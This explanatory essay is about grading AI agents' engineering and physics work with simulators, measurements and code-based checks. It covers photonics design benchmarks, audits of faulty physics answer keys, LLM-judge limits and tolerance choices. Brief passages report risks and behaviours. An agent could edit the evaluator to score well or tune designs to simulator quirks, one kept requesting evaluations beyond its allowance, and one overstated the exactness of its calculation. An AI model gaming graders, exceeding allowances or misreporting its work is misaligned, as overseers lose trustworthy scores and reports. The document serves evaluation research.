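# Physics simulators and laboratory measurements as graders of AI reasoning

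## What it means to grade reasoning by physical outcomes

Outcome grading scores an AI model's submission by what happens when someone simulates, builds or measures it. The submission might be an optical chip, a building frame or a proposed law of motion, and the score comes from a physics simulation or a laboratory instrument. Most tests of AI models instead compare the model's answer with a stored correct one, or give it to a reader, now usually another AI model, with a list of things to look for.

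*PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), a set of engineering problems for AI agents, includes a task that shows the difference well. An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools, such as code execution or a simulator. In this task, it has to design a chip that takes in light at 1303, 1305, 1307 and 1309 nanometres along one path and sends each wavelength to its own output. Four pairs of microscopic rings sit beside the path. A ring traps light whose wavelength fits a whole number of times around it, so each pair can pull one wavelength off the path, and a small heater on each ring fine-tunes the fit. But a heater meant for one ring also warms its neighbour, and a change that separates the wavelengths more cleanly can use more power.

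### Three ways to score the same chip

Suppose an agent submits a layout for this chip and a report explaining it. One grader could compare the layout with a reference answer, a stored correct answer such as an expert's layout with particular ring sizes and gaps. Another could score the report against a rubric (a list of criteria), giving credit if the agent estimates the light lost at each output and accounts for heat spreading between rings. This second method is a form of artifact grading, which scores the submitted document, code or drawing itself by rubric, judge or format check.

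Momeni and colleagues grade by outcome. Their evaluator rebuilds the chip from the agent's code, simulates the light, currents and heat, and calculates a set of observables (quantities that a simulator computes or an instrument measures). At least half the light at each wavelength must reach the right output (a loss of no more than 3 decibels), and no more than about 1.6% of the light at any other channel's wavelength may leak into that output (−18 decibels). The evaluator computes both amounts from the simulation, so the agent's report doesn't affect them.

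A tolerance is the permitted deviation from a target value, and someone has to choose it because physics doesn't determine how much deviation is reasonable. Momeni and colleagues allow 5%, which is looser than it sounds because they apply it to decibel figures, and decibels are logarithmic. The leakage limit moves from −18 dB to −17.1 dB, which allows about 23% more stray light.

Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the graded aspects of the real system. For this chip, the simulator has to model the heat flow between rings roughly correctly, but it doesn't need to model how well the chip would survive a fall. Momeni and colleagues warn that a design that passes their evaluator may still be hard to manufacture or behave differently in an experiment.

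### Why a stored answer fails for open-ended work

Eleven combinations of model and agent software attempted the four-wavelength chip, and their final layouts differ in how much room the wiring takes and where the electrical contacts sit. Grading them against a single reference layout would penalise differences that may not affect the light. The answer key could store the required performance instead, but the grader would then have to work out how each new layout performs, which is outcome grading.

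The best design may also be unknown. Another task from the same collection asks agents to recreate a published beam splitter and improve on it if they can. The penalty is the worst of three errors across the wavelength range, scaled so that the published performance is 1.0. Google's Gemini 4 Argon lowered this to 0.418. Grading against an answer key based on the published device would have counted such improvements as mistakes.

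And the key may simply be wrong. In physics this has turned out to be common.

### The re-grading of six physics benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers use to compare models. In mid-2026 the leading models still scored badly on several physics benchmarks. A group led from Yale University asked physicists to find out why (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*).

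OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 502 questions from four benchmarks, and the original graders rejected its answers to 250 of them. Physics PhD students then read each question, the reference solution, the model's answer and a preliminary AI-written review. They attributed 143 of the rejections to benchmark errors (a defective question or a wrong key), 95 to grader errors (a correct answer marked wrong) and 12 to model errors.

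One defective question asks for the minimum speed of a medium through which two spacecraft fly, and its reference answer is a long expression that simplifies to zero. Another asks for an electron's time of flight but gives neither a distance nor any timing data. On a problem about a diver slowing down in water, the grader gave no credit to an answer that the reviewer found identical to the reference.

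For the other two benchmarks, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, specialists reviewed every question in the audited set, whether or not the model had failed it, and fixed the faulty ones where they could. The answer to one CritPt question was an energy that could differ by a factor of four depending on a convention the question didn't specify.

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Average score before | Average score after |
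|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unavailable | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | unavailable | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The scores are GPT-5.6 Sol's average over repeated attempts. The "after" column includes only the questions kept after the audit, so the two columns are scores on somewhat different tests. For CritPt, the "before" score covers all 70 challenges and the "after" score covers 54. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that the CritPt score rose from 32% to 94.4%, but the higher figure counts a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

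The count of 12 model errors is somewhat uncertain because the reviewers sometimes disagreed. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed on the labels for 56 of them, which a third review settled. Most of those disagreements were over whether the question or the grader was at fault, which doesn't affect the count of model errors. Only 22 involved a possible model error, so even if every one of them had been labeled a model error, the total would be at most 34 of 250. This doesn't account for possible mistakes in the 54 cases that only one person reviewed, but the broad finding looks reliable.

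The figure of 12 in 250 is not the model's error rate, though. When a question was defective, the reviewers recorded a benchmark error even if the model had also made a mistake. They examined only rejected answers in these four benchmarks, so they would have missed a wrong answer that matched a wrong key. The model still failed about a fifth of its attempts on the corrected HLE-Physics questions.

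The bad scores had persisted partly because they were believable. In the essay *Is Physics Dead?*, Sous (2026), one of the audit's leaders, points out that deciding which calculation matters is often the hardest part of physics, so a model could plausibly be superb at mathematics and poor at physics. He also notes that the newer GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on CritPt. Such a plateau can come from the models or from the answer key, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

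Writing harder questions does not solve the problem. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague built a test, TheoPhysEval, from small findings that physicists had never published, each representing about a day of a top expert's work. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the 50 problems, according to *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026). The model also disputed some of the experts' answers, and several experts then found small mistakes in their calculations, according to *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article on AI in physics. Raju does not plan a second edition. The article argues that tests of this kind are now limited by the ability of the people who write the answer key.

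Answer keys can be wrong in subjects other than physics too. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and found the key wrong on 63 of 69 disputed questions. Those errors affect about 1% of the questions, which hardly matters for a model that scores 60% but can account for much of the difference between models that score in the high nineties.

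### What a reader of the submission cannot see

Artifact grading does not need a single correct answer, since a rubric can reward many different designs. The best AI judges read about as well as people do, so poor reading is usually not the method's weakness. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on 2,458 cases, each with one output, one criterion and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. On a scale where guessing earns 50, the best judge scored 94.7 on research reports and 89.4 on records of coding agents at work, while human annotators scored 94.5 and 90.5.

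Before the test, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that nobody could settle from the available evidence. A judge that has only a report cannot settle a criterion such as "The chip loses less than 3 decibels." If the agent states a loss of 2 decibels, the judge can confirm only that the report contains that figure. In one run that Momeni and colleagues describe, Gemini 4 Argon called its heat calculation exact although it had treated heaters in isolation, while the evaluator modelled all thirty heat sources together. A judge without the evaluator's thermal model would have had to notice the omission for itself.

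*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the text of a criterion, without the answer, predicts an AI judge's verdict better than chance. The paper establishes only an association, part of which may arise because some criteria are easier to meet than others, not because the judge is biased. *RubricCraft* (2026) treats the evidence a judge receives as a source of error separate from the judge's skill and the quality of the rubric.

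In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models propose structural designs while a physics engine calculated whether each design met the building code under gravity, wind and earthquake loads. When they instead let an AI judge decide which designs to accept without seeing simulator output, and kept everything else the same, 58.43% of the designs it accepted broke the code. They conclude that reliable design depends less on using a stronger model to propose designs than on having a judge that the model cannot influence.

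The comparison is somewhat biased, because the physics engine that was removed from the acceptance decision was still used to determine which accepted designs counted as failures. A judge with access to the engine's numbers would presumably have done much better, but most of the grading would then have come from the engine.

Checking that submitted code runs is a step closer to grading an outcome, but it is still not enough. *OceanCoder* (2026) describes a manual audit of 100 AI-written simulation programs for ocean engineering. Seventy ran to completion, but 22 of those failed the engineering task, for instance because the program modelled a different structure from the one in the specification. A fuller check, which examined both the physical model each program built and its results, matched the human auditors' verdicts on all 100. Outcome graders can also reject correct work, so to reach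 this agreement the developers had to make the check ignore harmless differences, such as two ways of writing the same angle.

### Where a physical verdict comes from

A simulator is the cheapest way to grade reasoning by physical outcomes, and most tests use one. It computes what would happen, given the equations and material properties its makers put in.

A new measurement does not depend on those equations. According to The News International, Logan Wright at Yale designs experiments in which machines control every input and output, then gives an AI model control of the machines. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude chooses the shapes of laser pulses that strike a rubidium atom and collects the data. The system can do a week's worth of human work in one night. If Claude predicted the effect of a new pulse shape, the atom's response would show whether the prediction was right, and no expert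 would need to know the answer beforehand.

The verdict can also come from a record of past measurements, which the evaluator keeps hidden because a model that has seen it can repeat it. The record resembles an answer key, but an instrument produced it, so it contains measurement errors rather than an expert's algebra mistakes. Jiang and colleagues combine measurement with simulation. Once an agent has settled on a building design, they test it against recorded earthquake motions that were not used in the search. The shaking is measured, but a simulator computes how the building responds. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposing designs, 91% of their system's designs met the building code during the search and 61% passed the hidden earthquake test.

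Engineering limits apply to results from any of these sources. The simulator computes the temperature of the hottest point on the four-wavelength chip, but the people who set the task chose the 340-kelvin maximum. Jiang and colleagues trace every limit in their tests to a numbered clause in a building code. A physical verdict therefore always depends partly on human choices, and a design can fail because it performs badly or because the limit is strict.

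### Trusting a result without following the reasoning

All this bears on oversight, specifically whether reviewers can trust a result when they could not have produced or checked the reasoning behind it. Wright expects that an AI will soon design an experiment that humans cannot understand, and a model has already corrected calculations by TheoPhysEval's physicists.

Without following the agent's argument, a reviewer who knows nothing about optical rings can see that enough light reaches each of the chip's outputs. The reviewer must instead trust that the simulator is accurate in the ways that matter for this design, that the observables cover what the chip is for, and that the agent could not influence the verdict.

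Even then, the result justifies trusting the chip, but not the reasoning behind it. When GPT-6 Astra worked on this task, its first valid design had a penalty of 2.584 (lower is better), a later one had 0.944, and the final one had 0.315. According to the log, the drop to 0.944 came from the idea of giving the rings in a pair unequal sizes to suppress unwanted resonances. A blind search that happened to find the same sizes would have received the same score.

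## How a simulator turns a submitted design into a score

The four-wavelength chip is one of 26 tasks that Momeni and colleagues built around photonics, the engineering of devices that guide light. In the 16 Design tasks, the agent receives a functional specification and has to invent the device. The devices range from a single bend in a waveguide (a channel that carries light) to full chips with nearly 500 elements, and 14 of the 16 tasks combine optics with electric currents and heat. In the ten Reimplementation tasks, the agent has to reconstruct a device from a published paper, always a single optical component, and then match or improve on its performance.

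All 26 tasks go through the same sequence of steps, and a score can go wrong at any of them.

### From specification to frozen submission

The specification describes what to build, which limits to respect and which number, the figure of merit J, to minimise. For the four-wavelength chip, J is a weighted sum of ten penalties. These include errors in the channels, which count fully, unwanted extra peaks (weight 0.25), power use (0.20) and chip size (0.10). An agent that optimises well will follow these weights even where they are unwise. A forgotten requirement is worse, because no later step adds it. Before releasing a Design task, the experts behind it build a reference design that passes the final evaluator. This shows that the specification can be met, but not that it is the right one.

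The agent then gets two hours and a workspace with a starter design, Python, engineering software and, for the four-wavelength chip, a local copy of the fabrication-rule check. The evaluator's code and reference data stay in a separate container (an isolated software environment), because an agent that could read or edit them could score well without a good design.

While working, the agent can request a limited number of trial evaluations, up to 40 on a Design task. Each one returns whether the design ran, which checks it failed and, if it passed them all, how well it performed. When GPT-6 Astra worked on the four-wavelength chip, early results showed that the heaters were too hot. It widened them from 3.3 micrometres to between 5.4 and 6.6, and later tried closed, ring-shaped heaters. It produced its first valid design at the sixth trial evaluation and its best at the sixteenth.

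This feedback is less useful when a design fails early. On a task with eight optical inputs, Gemini 4 Argon's trial evaluations all stopped at checks on the layout file's organisation, so the agent never learned how its approximate heat calculation affected performance. Muse Wonder used up its allowance of trial evaluations on one task and then kept requesting more. Trial feedback can also let an agent tune its design to the simulator's peculiarities as well as to the physics. For the four-wavelength chip, the trial evaluator runs the same scientific evaluation as the final one, and the final grading has no unseen conditions that would reveal such tuning.

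The submission, which for the four-wavelength chip is a single Python file, is frozen when time runs out. A good design that the agent has since overwritten earns no credit, so the agent has to keep track of its versions. After its last experiment made its chip worse, GPT-6 Astra went back to the sixteenth version and confirmed that the file matched before finishing.

### Rebuilding and checking the design

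A fresh container without network access runs the frozen file and generates the layout again. If the code depends on something that exists only in the agent's workspace, the rebuild fails. The evaluator also records a digital fingerprint of the submission and of its own software, so others can identify exactly what produced a score. For GPT-6 Astra's chip, the rebuilt design gave J = 0.314836, the same as the trial evaluation to six decimal places.

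The design then has to pass its validity gates, the checks that come before any credit for performance. The simplest task has 13 named gates and the most complicated has 51. They fall into a few groups:

- **Design rules** cover what a factory can make, such as minimum widths and spacings. All 16 Design tasks have them, and 15 use an openly available set of rules from a chip-making process.
- **Connectivity checks** compare the layout with the intended circuit, to find light paths that lead to the wrong place, short circuits and broken wires.
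- **Operating limits** apply to quantities such as voltage, current density and temperature.
- **Numerical checks** ask whether the simulation itself is believable.

Design rules and connectivity need separate checks because a factory can still make a chip that is wired incorrectly. One submission for a four-port optical switch satisfied every fabrication rule, although two of its heaters were each connected to three separate pieces of wiring. The connectivity check caught the mistake. Without it, the mistake would have been caught only if a later check detected that the heaters could not be controlled properly, which one did in this case.

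The numerical checks test whether the simulation itself can be trusted. A passive device can't emit more light than it receives, so for the beam splitter the evaluator rejects any result in which the output exceeds 1.01 times the input. The simulated light must also have almost died away by the end of the run, because stopping too early gives unreliable results.

Gates can also be too strict and reject good designs, or too loose and accept bad ones. Momeni and colleagues tested theirs with reference designs and with deliberately broken submissions, including forged scores, short-circuited heaters and devices that created light. The gates rejected the broken submissions. This is good evidence that the gates catch the faults the testers thought of, but much weaker evidence that they catch others. In two extra tasks that encouraged agents to attack the evaluator, none tried to in the completed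 runs.

### From simulation to observables

A real chip never exactly matches its drawing, so some evaluators simulate several fabrication corners, which are versions of the design with small manufacturing or operating variations. For a modulator (a device that writes an electrical signal onto light), the five corners are the design as drawn, slightly narrower, slightly wider, cold and hot. The most demanding tasks have 12 corners and require a programmable mesh of light paths to perform five different mathematical operations. Each operation must work with one fixed set of heater settings across all 12 corners and 11 wavelengths, so one design requires 660 evaluations.

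Other tasks, including several based on published devices, test only the design as drawn. A high score on these tasks gives no information about how well the device would tolerate manufacturing errors.

The evaluator next reduces the simulation output to observables, whose names can sound broader than what they measure. One task is to design a device that picks out a particular combination of light across several inputs and rejects the rest. Its "worst leakage" is the worst over a fixed list of unwanted combinations, so a combination outside the list could leak more. In the four-port switch task, the agent's control program has to handle 416 routing requests correctly, but the optical targets apply to a separate set of 2,400 simulated cases, not to every request.

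The evaluator scores one of the spectrometers, which identify the wavelengths in a beam, on both its mean error over 1,080 test spectra and its mean error over the worst 108. With only the overall mean, a device could score well despite failing badly on a tenth of the spectra.

### One design, three metrics

J can't be averaged across tasks because it means something different in each. For the waveguide bend it is a loss in decibels, and for the four-wavelength chip it is the sum of ten penalties. The evaluator therefore converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

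S = 1 / (1 + J/c)

The score is S = 1/(1 + J/c), where c is a reference value for the task. S is 0.25 when J is three times c, 0.5 when J equals c, and 0.75 when J is a third of c. Each of these cuts in J to a third of its previous value adds 0.25 to the score, but the next such cut, to a ninth of c, adds only 0.15, raising the score to 0.9.

For Reimplementation tasks, c is the published device's J, so a score above 0.5 means that the agent beat the publication. For Design tasks, c is a scale that the task writers chose, so a score above 0.5 doesn't mean that the agent beat a published device. GPT-6 Astra's final score of 0.846 on the four-wavelength chip implies that c is about 1.73 for that task. By the same formula, the model's first valid design would have scored 0.40.

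The choice of c can give a good device a low score. One task asks for a waveguide crossing, where light should go straight through an intersection. GPT-6 Astra's design had a worst-case loss of 0.142 decibels, so about 97% of the light got through. It scored only 0.22 because the reference loss is about 0.04 decibels, or 99% transmission. The difference may hardly matter to an engineer who needs one crossing, but it would matter a great deal on a chip where light passes through a hundred of them.

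With N tasks, the three metrics are:

- valid submission rate = (number of valid submissions) / N
- engineering pass rate = (number of submissions that are valid and meet every performance target within the 5% tolerance) / N
- mean normalised score = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N, where an invalid submission has S = 0

A design can do well on one measure and poorly on another. GPT-6.1 Sol submitted a five-ring filter that passed every gate, so it counts as fully valid. However, it fails the engineering test, and its score of 0.009 adds almost nothing to the mean. That score means its J was more than a hundred times the reference value.

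### What the agents achieved

Momeni and colleagues tested 11 combinations of model and agent software, in most cases once per task.

| Model | Agent software | Design score | Reimplementation score | Overall score | Passed, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 0.510 | 0.417 | 0.474 | 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 0.429 | 0.347 | 0.397 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex CLI | 0.393 | 0.399 | 0.395 | 5 |
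| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 0.326 | 0.348 | 0.334 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (high effort) | Claude Code | 0.316 | 0.328 | 0.321 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | mini-SWE-agent | 0.216 | 0.308 | 0.252 | 4 |
| Muse Wonder (high effort) | Muse Code | 0.172 | 0.353 | 0.242 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 0.195 | 0.295 | 0.233 | 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Code | 0.184 | 0.283 | 0.222 | 3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (max effort) | mini-SWE-agent | 0.098 | 0.236 | 0.151 | 2 |
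| GLM 5.3 Flash (high effort) | Claude Code | 0.061 | 0.229 | 0.125 | 2 |

The best overall score is 0.474, and the best pass rate is 5 of 26 tasks, or 19.2%. The pass rate barely differs between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol passed four tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed five, although GPT-6 Astra's mean score was twice as high.

A valid design can still fail its task. All 16 of GPT-6 Astra's designs on the Design tasks were valid, but only nine scored at least 0.5, three scored at least 0.75, and two passed. No other configuration passed more than two Design tasks.

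This is partly because a design must meet every target at once to pass. The eight-wavelength version of the chip has at least 27 requirements: three for each channel, plus limits on loss, leakage and leftover light. If a design had a 95% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all 27 only about a quarter of the time. J instead adds the penalties together, so a very good channel can make up for a mediocre one. It also rewards things that the pass test leaves out, such as a small chip. An agent that minimises J, as instructed, therefore isn't quite aiming for a pass. In some cases the evaluator doesn't include the pass threshold at all. For the waveguide bend, it scores only the loss, and Momeni and colleagues chose 96% transmission as the standard when they reported the results.

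The 19.2% figure is the share of tasks on which one attempt of about two hours met a long list of conditions, some of which the task's objective did not single out. So I would not read it as the share of engineering problems that these agents can handle.

### Where the designs failed

All 110 Reimplementation submissions were valid. About 40% of the 176 Design submissions were invalid (the paper gives both 70 and 69 as the count).

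The reasons designs were invalid differed by model. Gemini 4 Argon's designs most often broke physical limits (on 7 of the 16 tasks), while Muse Wonder's more often had errors in geometry (7) and wiring (6). GLM 5.3 Flash, at its high-effort setting, made geometry errors on 14 tasks. The strongest models rarely produced invalid designs; GPT-6.1 Sol had two and Opus 5.5 had one.

The better models still made such errors, but they fixed them. GPT-6 Astra received error messages or warnings on 148 of its trial evaluations for Design tasks and still ended with 16 valid designs. Because the gates provided feedback as well as filtering designs, the validity rate partly measures how well an agent repairs a design using that feedback.

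An evaluator can report which limit a design broke, but not why the agent broke it. To find out why, Momeni and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read 89 logs of agents at work and look for 14 kinds of mistake. This is artifact grading of the process, and no human has validated the labels. In one log, GPT-5.6 Sol found that GLM 5.3 Flash had discovered a sign error and calculated the correction, but then kept using the old method. It also found checks too weak to support the agent's claims in half of Gemini 4 Argon's 14 Design logs.

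Other labels are harder to interpret. The reviewer found violated instructions or constraints in six of Opus 5.5's eight Design logs. Only one of Opus 5.5's designs in the whole set was invalid, so at least five of those six runs produced a valid design. The violations evidently did not usually stop a design from working.

The reviewer found even fewer mistakes in Reimplementation. Of 24 logs in which the agent failed to beat the published device, 21 showed no mistake apart from violated instructions. In one of these, GPT-6 Astra used 30 trial evaluations on the waveguide crossing, made no identifiable error, and ended with more than three times the published loss. The reviewer may have missed subtle mistakes, or the agents may have searched sensibly and run out of time. Some published figures may also be hard to reach in this evaluator, because the task authors evaluated their own reconstructions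 only where they could. The evaluator's results can differ from the published ones. Gemini 4 Argon's first reconstruction of the beam splitter, based on the paper's geometry, had a J of 0.819, better than the published reference of 1.0.

### More time and repeated attempts

The only test of whether a larger budget would help the agents used GLM 5.3 Flash (at max effort), one of the weakest models in the comparison. Raising the limits from two hours and 40 trial evaluations to four hours and 60 increased its mean Design score from 0.098 to 0.150 and its valid designs from three to six. Most of the score gain came from two tasks that went from invalid to scores of about 0.37. Ten tasks still had no valid design.

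The number of trial evaluations usually didn't limit the model's score. It used 13 on average under the smaller budget and 21 under the larger one. On three tasks it had four hours and requested none. On the waveguide bend it went from 5 trial evaluations to all 60, and its score fell from 0.621 to 0.546. Each budget had only one run, so some of these changes are luck. We also can't learn much about GPT-6 Astra from this experiment, because that model's mean best Design score was still rising late in its runs, from 0.473 after 20 trial evaluations to 0.510 at the end.

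Chance strongly affects scores on individual tasks. Sonnet 5.5 attempted the full benchmark three times, and its overall score averaged 0.316, with a standard deviation of only 0.011. But it scored 0.133, 0.080 and 0.343 on the four-wavelength chip, and 0.340, 0.117 and 0 (an invalid design) on the eight-wavelength version. It failed three other Design tasks every time.

Changing the agent software had a similar effect. When Sonnet 5.5 used mini-SWE-agent instead of Claude Code, its Design average rose only from 0.316 to 0.341, but its score on the four-wavelength chip jumped from 0.133 to 0.802. A single run is therefore not enough to tell whether a model can design a particular device. The averages are more stable, though small gaps between adjacent entries in the table are still within the noise.

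### When the agent builds the simulation

In the pipeline described so far, the evaluator controls the simulator and the agent supplies only a design, so experts can write every check in advance, test it on known cases and apply it identically to all submissions. This works because submissions have a fixed form, so the evaluator knows which layer of the file contains the heaters and where the light enters.

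In other tests the agent has to produce the simulation itself, and an early way to grade it was to compare its output with a stored value. *FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gave models problems to solve with COMSOL, a commercial program for finite element analysis, which divides an object into small pieces and solves the physical equations across them. The model had to write the commands that set up the geometry, materials, physics and solver. The main set had 15 problems adapted from COMSOL's tutorials, and the strictest metric counted only answers within 10% of the target.

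Models of that period, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rarely got far enough for this to be informative, so Mudur and colleagues added partial measures, such as the share of commands that ran (88% for the best method) and the similarity between the model's set-up and the reference solution. These measures are weak evidence of correctness, since a command can run and still use the wrong units. The final number is a better test, but it can be right even when parts of the simulation are wrong. A second set of 200 problems had no target values, so its grading relied on the partial measures.

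### Letting another agent take the measurements

In *PhysCodeGym*, Shao, He and colleagues (2026) face the same problem without a target number. Each of their 156 tasks shows an agent an eight-second video of a scene, such as a ball rolling or wine filling a glass. The agent has to write a program that recreates the scene in Blender, a 3D graphics package with built-in physics simulation. The motion must come from simulated forces and contacts, because an agent could reproduce the video by moving the ball along a scripted path without modelling why it moves.

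Agents can write such a program in many ways. One may build a table as a solid block and another as a surface that pushes objects upwards, and they can name the parts as they like. A check written in advance couldn't locate the parts it has to measure. Shao and colleagues instead have people write a rubric for each task that lists the physical requirements and the evidence needed to judge them. A second AI agent then reads the submitted program, identifies which object plays which role, and writes and runs its own code to measure the scene.

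These measurements reveal faults that a viewer would miss. GPT-6 Astra's recreation of a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of swinging balls, received full marks for its objects and events. But the balls began with about 5.0 millijoules of energy and later had 9.4 millijoules from their height alone, though nothing had supplied the extra energy.

For some tasks the verifying agent also changes the scene and runs it again. In one GPT-6 Astra billiards scene, every check on the original motion passed. But when the verifier sent the cue ball towards the edge, the ball rolled off the table and stayed in the air at its original height for 124 frames. In a control version where the support ended at the table's edge, the ball fell with normal gravitational acceleration, which shows that the fault was in the submission, not the intervention. Fabrication corners are a milder version of this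 test, since they also check a submission outside the one case in which it looks good.

This flexibility makes the grader harder to trust, because each submission gets different measurement code and the verifying agent could misidentify an object or measure the wrong thing. Shao and colleagues checked the method by inserting known defects into scenes, and they call their validity scores provisional. I think the design is sensible for submissions with no fixed form, but where a fixed form is possible, checks written in advance are easier to test and to compare across agents.

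The scoring also penalizes physical errors less heavily, because physical validity is one of six measures in the overall score rather than a requirement that a design must meet. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recreated a scene with quail eggs in which two of the resting eggs overlapped throughout, but still scored 0.660 overall. GPT-6 Luna's version of avocado halves falling into water got full marks for physical validity but zero for reproducing the events in the video. Across all the tasks, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 0.663. It scored 0.768 for physical validity, 0.805 for events and only 0.324 for how closely the motion overlapped with the video.

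### Checking results against textbook physics

A third option is to check the results against general physical knowledge. *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) describes an agent that designs and simulates particle detectors. A separate module compares its results with a database of textbook facts, such as how much light a material emits when a particle passes through it. The module checks that the sensors don't detect more light than the material produced and that the light increases in proportion to the energy deposited. It also flags a light yield that differs from the predicted value by more than a factor of two. The database contains no target designs or measured performance, so the agent can't look up the answer.

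Such checks have an advantage over an answer key because they can apply to a detector that nobody has built. But they only rule out results that conflict with the physics in the database, so a simulation can pass all of them and still describe the wrong detector.

The resulting errors can be large, as the agent's two attempts to simulate existing detectors show. For ProtoDUNE-SP, a prototype neutrino detector, it reported a detection efficiency of 100% and a light yield of 652.6 detected photons per megaelectronvolt of energy, more than 300 times the measured yield of 1.9 that Hill and Ryoo quote. The two figures are for different equipment, because the agent modelled 75 conventional light sensors, whereas the real detector used several other light-collecting technologies. Hill and Ryoo suggest treating the simulated results as upper bounds.

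The other case, the dark matter detector DarkSide-50, doesn't fit that reading. It has 38 light sensors and a measured yield of about 8,000 photons per megaelectronvolt. The agent's baseline had nearly twice as many sensors, 75, but a simulated yield of about 1,480 photons per megaelectronvolt, less than a fifth as much. The simulation was therefore too pessimistic here, although it was far too optimistic for ProtoDUNE-SP.

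The agent sometimes noticed a strange result but didn't investigate it. In a muon detector study, the spread in the energy that pions deposited was more than ten times larger for a cylindrical design than for either flat design. The agent recorded this but didn't check whether the geometry or a bug had caused it. All 20 tool runs in that study had completed successfully.

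## Engineering tolerances, safety limits and cost targets

Textbook physics can rule out an impossible result, but engineers use building codes, clearances, load limits and budgets to decide whether a possible design is good enough to build. A grader can apply the same rules without a stored answer.

A thicker copper cable loses less voltage because it has less resistance, but it costs more. Suppose a machine draws 50 amperes from a 230-volt supply 60 metres away, and the rules allow a voltage drop of 3%. A copper core of 10 square millimetres loses about 4.6% of the voltage, so it fails. Cores of 16 and 25 square millimetres lose about 2.9% and 1.8%, so both comply, but the thicker one uses 56% more copper.

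The cheapest compliant choice is easy to find for a single cable, but a real project has far more possible answers. In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ask agents to size switchboards, cable trays and 32 circuits together. They point out that two wiring schedules can pass every code check while one costs over 20% more to install than the other.

A hard constraint, such as the 3% limit, is a safety or feasibility limit, and an answer that violates it gets no credit for performance. Cost is an objective, which means that lower is always better and no value counts as finished. Other requirements set a target with a tolerance. A hole specified as 10 millimetres wide, for example, can be too wide or too narrow.

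### Tolerances on a shape

CADGenBench tests whether a model can produce a three-dimensional part as a computer-aided design (CAD) file. The grader compares each submission with a stored reference part, and it needs tolerances because two correct files rarely agree digit for digit. According to CADGenBench's *Metrics* page, a point on the submitted surface matches if its distance from the reference surface is at most 0.5% of the part's diagonal and the two surfaces face the same way to within 20 degrees. For a part with a 200-millimetre diagonal, the distance limit is 1 millimetre.

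A one-millimetre error is harmless on the outside of most brackets but may ruin a bolt hole. The grader therefore gives a separate score to the features that have to fit another part. A feature gets full credit if its volume overlaps the reference by at least 95% and none if the overlap is 80% or less, and the score rises linearly between those points. Ignoring the thin layer of surrounding material that the grader also compares, a hole meant to be 10 millimetres wide gets full credit at 10.2 millimetres, 0.6 at 10.6 and nothing at 11.2. Features that must seat together all get the lowest score among them, because a plate with three good holes and one bad one still won't bolt on.

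Whether 95% is the right threshold depends on what goes in the hole. An extra 0.2 millimetres is fine for a bolt with some play but would leave a bearing loose. A tolerance can be loose enough to pass parts that don't fit, or tight enough to fail parts that would work. A very tight tolerance can also fail parts because of errors in the comparison itself, such as a slight misalignment between the two shapes. CADGenBench corrects for misalignment by allowing shifts of up to 1% of the part's size and turns of up to 1 degree before it measures the fit. This correction could also hide a real error, such as a bolt pattern that is 2 millimetres out of place on a 200-millimetre part.

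A grader can sometimes test an assembly's function directly. *CAD-bench*, a set of 17 CAD tasks, includes gear trains and simulates the motion of rigid parts, which reduces the need to guess how much error a gear tooth can tolerate.

### Safety limits and margins

Engineering Bench's *CAD track · public leaderboard*, from a small public project, gives a typical strength limit. The steel in its tests yields (starts to deform permanently) at a stress of 250 megapascals. The grader requires a safety factor of at least 1.5, so the highest calculated stress must not exceed about 167 megapascals. A part that reaches 170 megapascals fails the test even though the simulated steel would not yield. Engineers keep such a margin to allow for what the calculation leaves out, such as flaws in the metal or unplanned loads.

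The grader would pass parts with no margin if the safety factor were 1.0. A factor of 3 would make it reject many sound parts and push designs towards needless weight. The exact value matters a lot when the agent also has to save weight, because it will tend to remove steel until the calculated stress is just below the limit, leaving the part with only the margin built into that limit. An allowance like the 5% that Momeni and colleagues apply to performance targets would be risky on a safety limit, because a good optimiser would use all of it.

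### What a broken limit costs

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents EngDesign, an early multi-field test that gives partial credit. Its 101 design tasks come from nine fields, including robotics, structures and chip design, and each has its own simulation or test script. Each task is scored on a 100-point rubric, so a stable controller that meets only some of its performance requirements might earn 20. Designs also receive a separate pass/fail verdict, and pass only if they meet every requirement.

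Partial credit helps track progress because it separates near misses from attempts that are far off. But the average partial credit can be fairly high even if every design is unsafe.

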